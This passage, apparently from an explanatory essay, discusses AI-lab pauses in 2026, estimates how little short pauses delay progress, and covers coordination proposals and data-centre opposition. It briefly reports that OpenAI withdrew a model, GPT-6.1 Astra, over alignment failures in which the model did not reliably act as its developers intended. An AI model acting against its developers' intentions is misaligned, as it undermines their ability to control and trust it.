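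In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. The company also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what Mowshowitz's *AI #188* calls alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably act as its developers intended. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November.

Short pauses in corporate research probably move distant dates very little. If effort triples every year and every company stops for two weeks, they lose two weeks of work at today's rate. A year later they can do that much work in about five days, so a technology expected in a year would arrive about five days late. If only one of four equal companies stops, the delay is about a day. These estimates hold only if the companies keep adding chips and staff during the pause. If their expansion stops too, the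 delay is the full two weeks, and it could be longer if the pause also holds back AI systems that would have sped up later research.

A single company's pause also can't delay the technology by much more than its lead. If OpenAI is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six, the rival reaches the same point after three. A longer delay requires the leading companies to agree to pause, or a government to force them to. That is more feasible with a handful of companies than it would have been with the thousands of independent inventors of 1880.

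*AI #197* reports that Amodei has called for companies to pace their progress together and, in a second essay, set out what a law on AI should contain. *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing at random among ten equally likely words. OpenAI would measure it after the first stage of training, so a limit based on it would not capture improvements from later stages, including the kind of training OpenAI paused in August.

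Local opposition to data centres may delay AI more than the companies' own pauses have. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years. That is a small part of what the largest technology companies plan to spend. But slower growth in computing power could delay a technology by years, while the pauses of 2026 probably caused delays of days or weeks.
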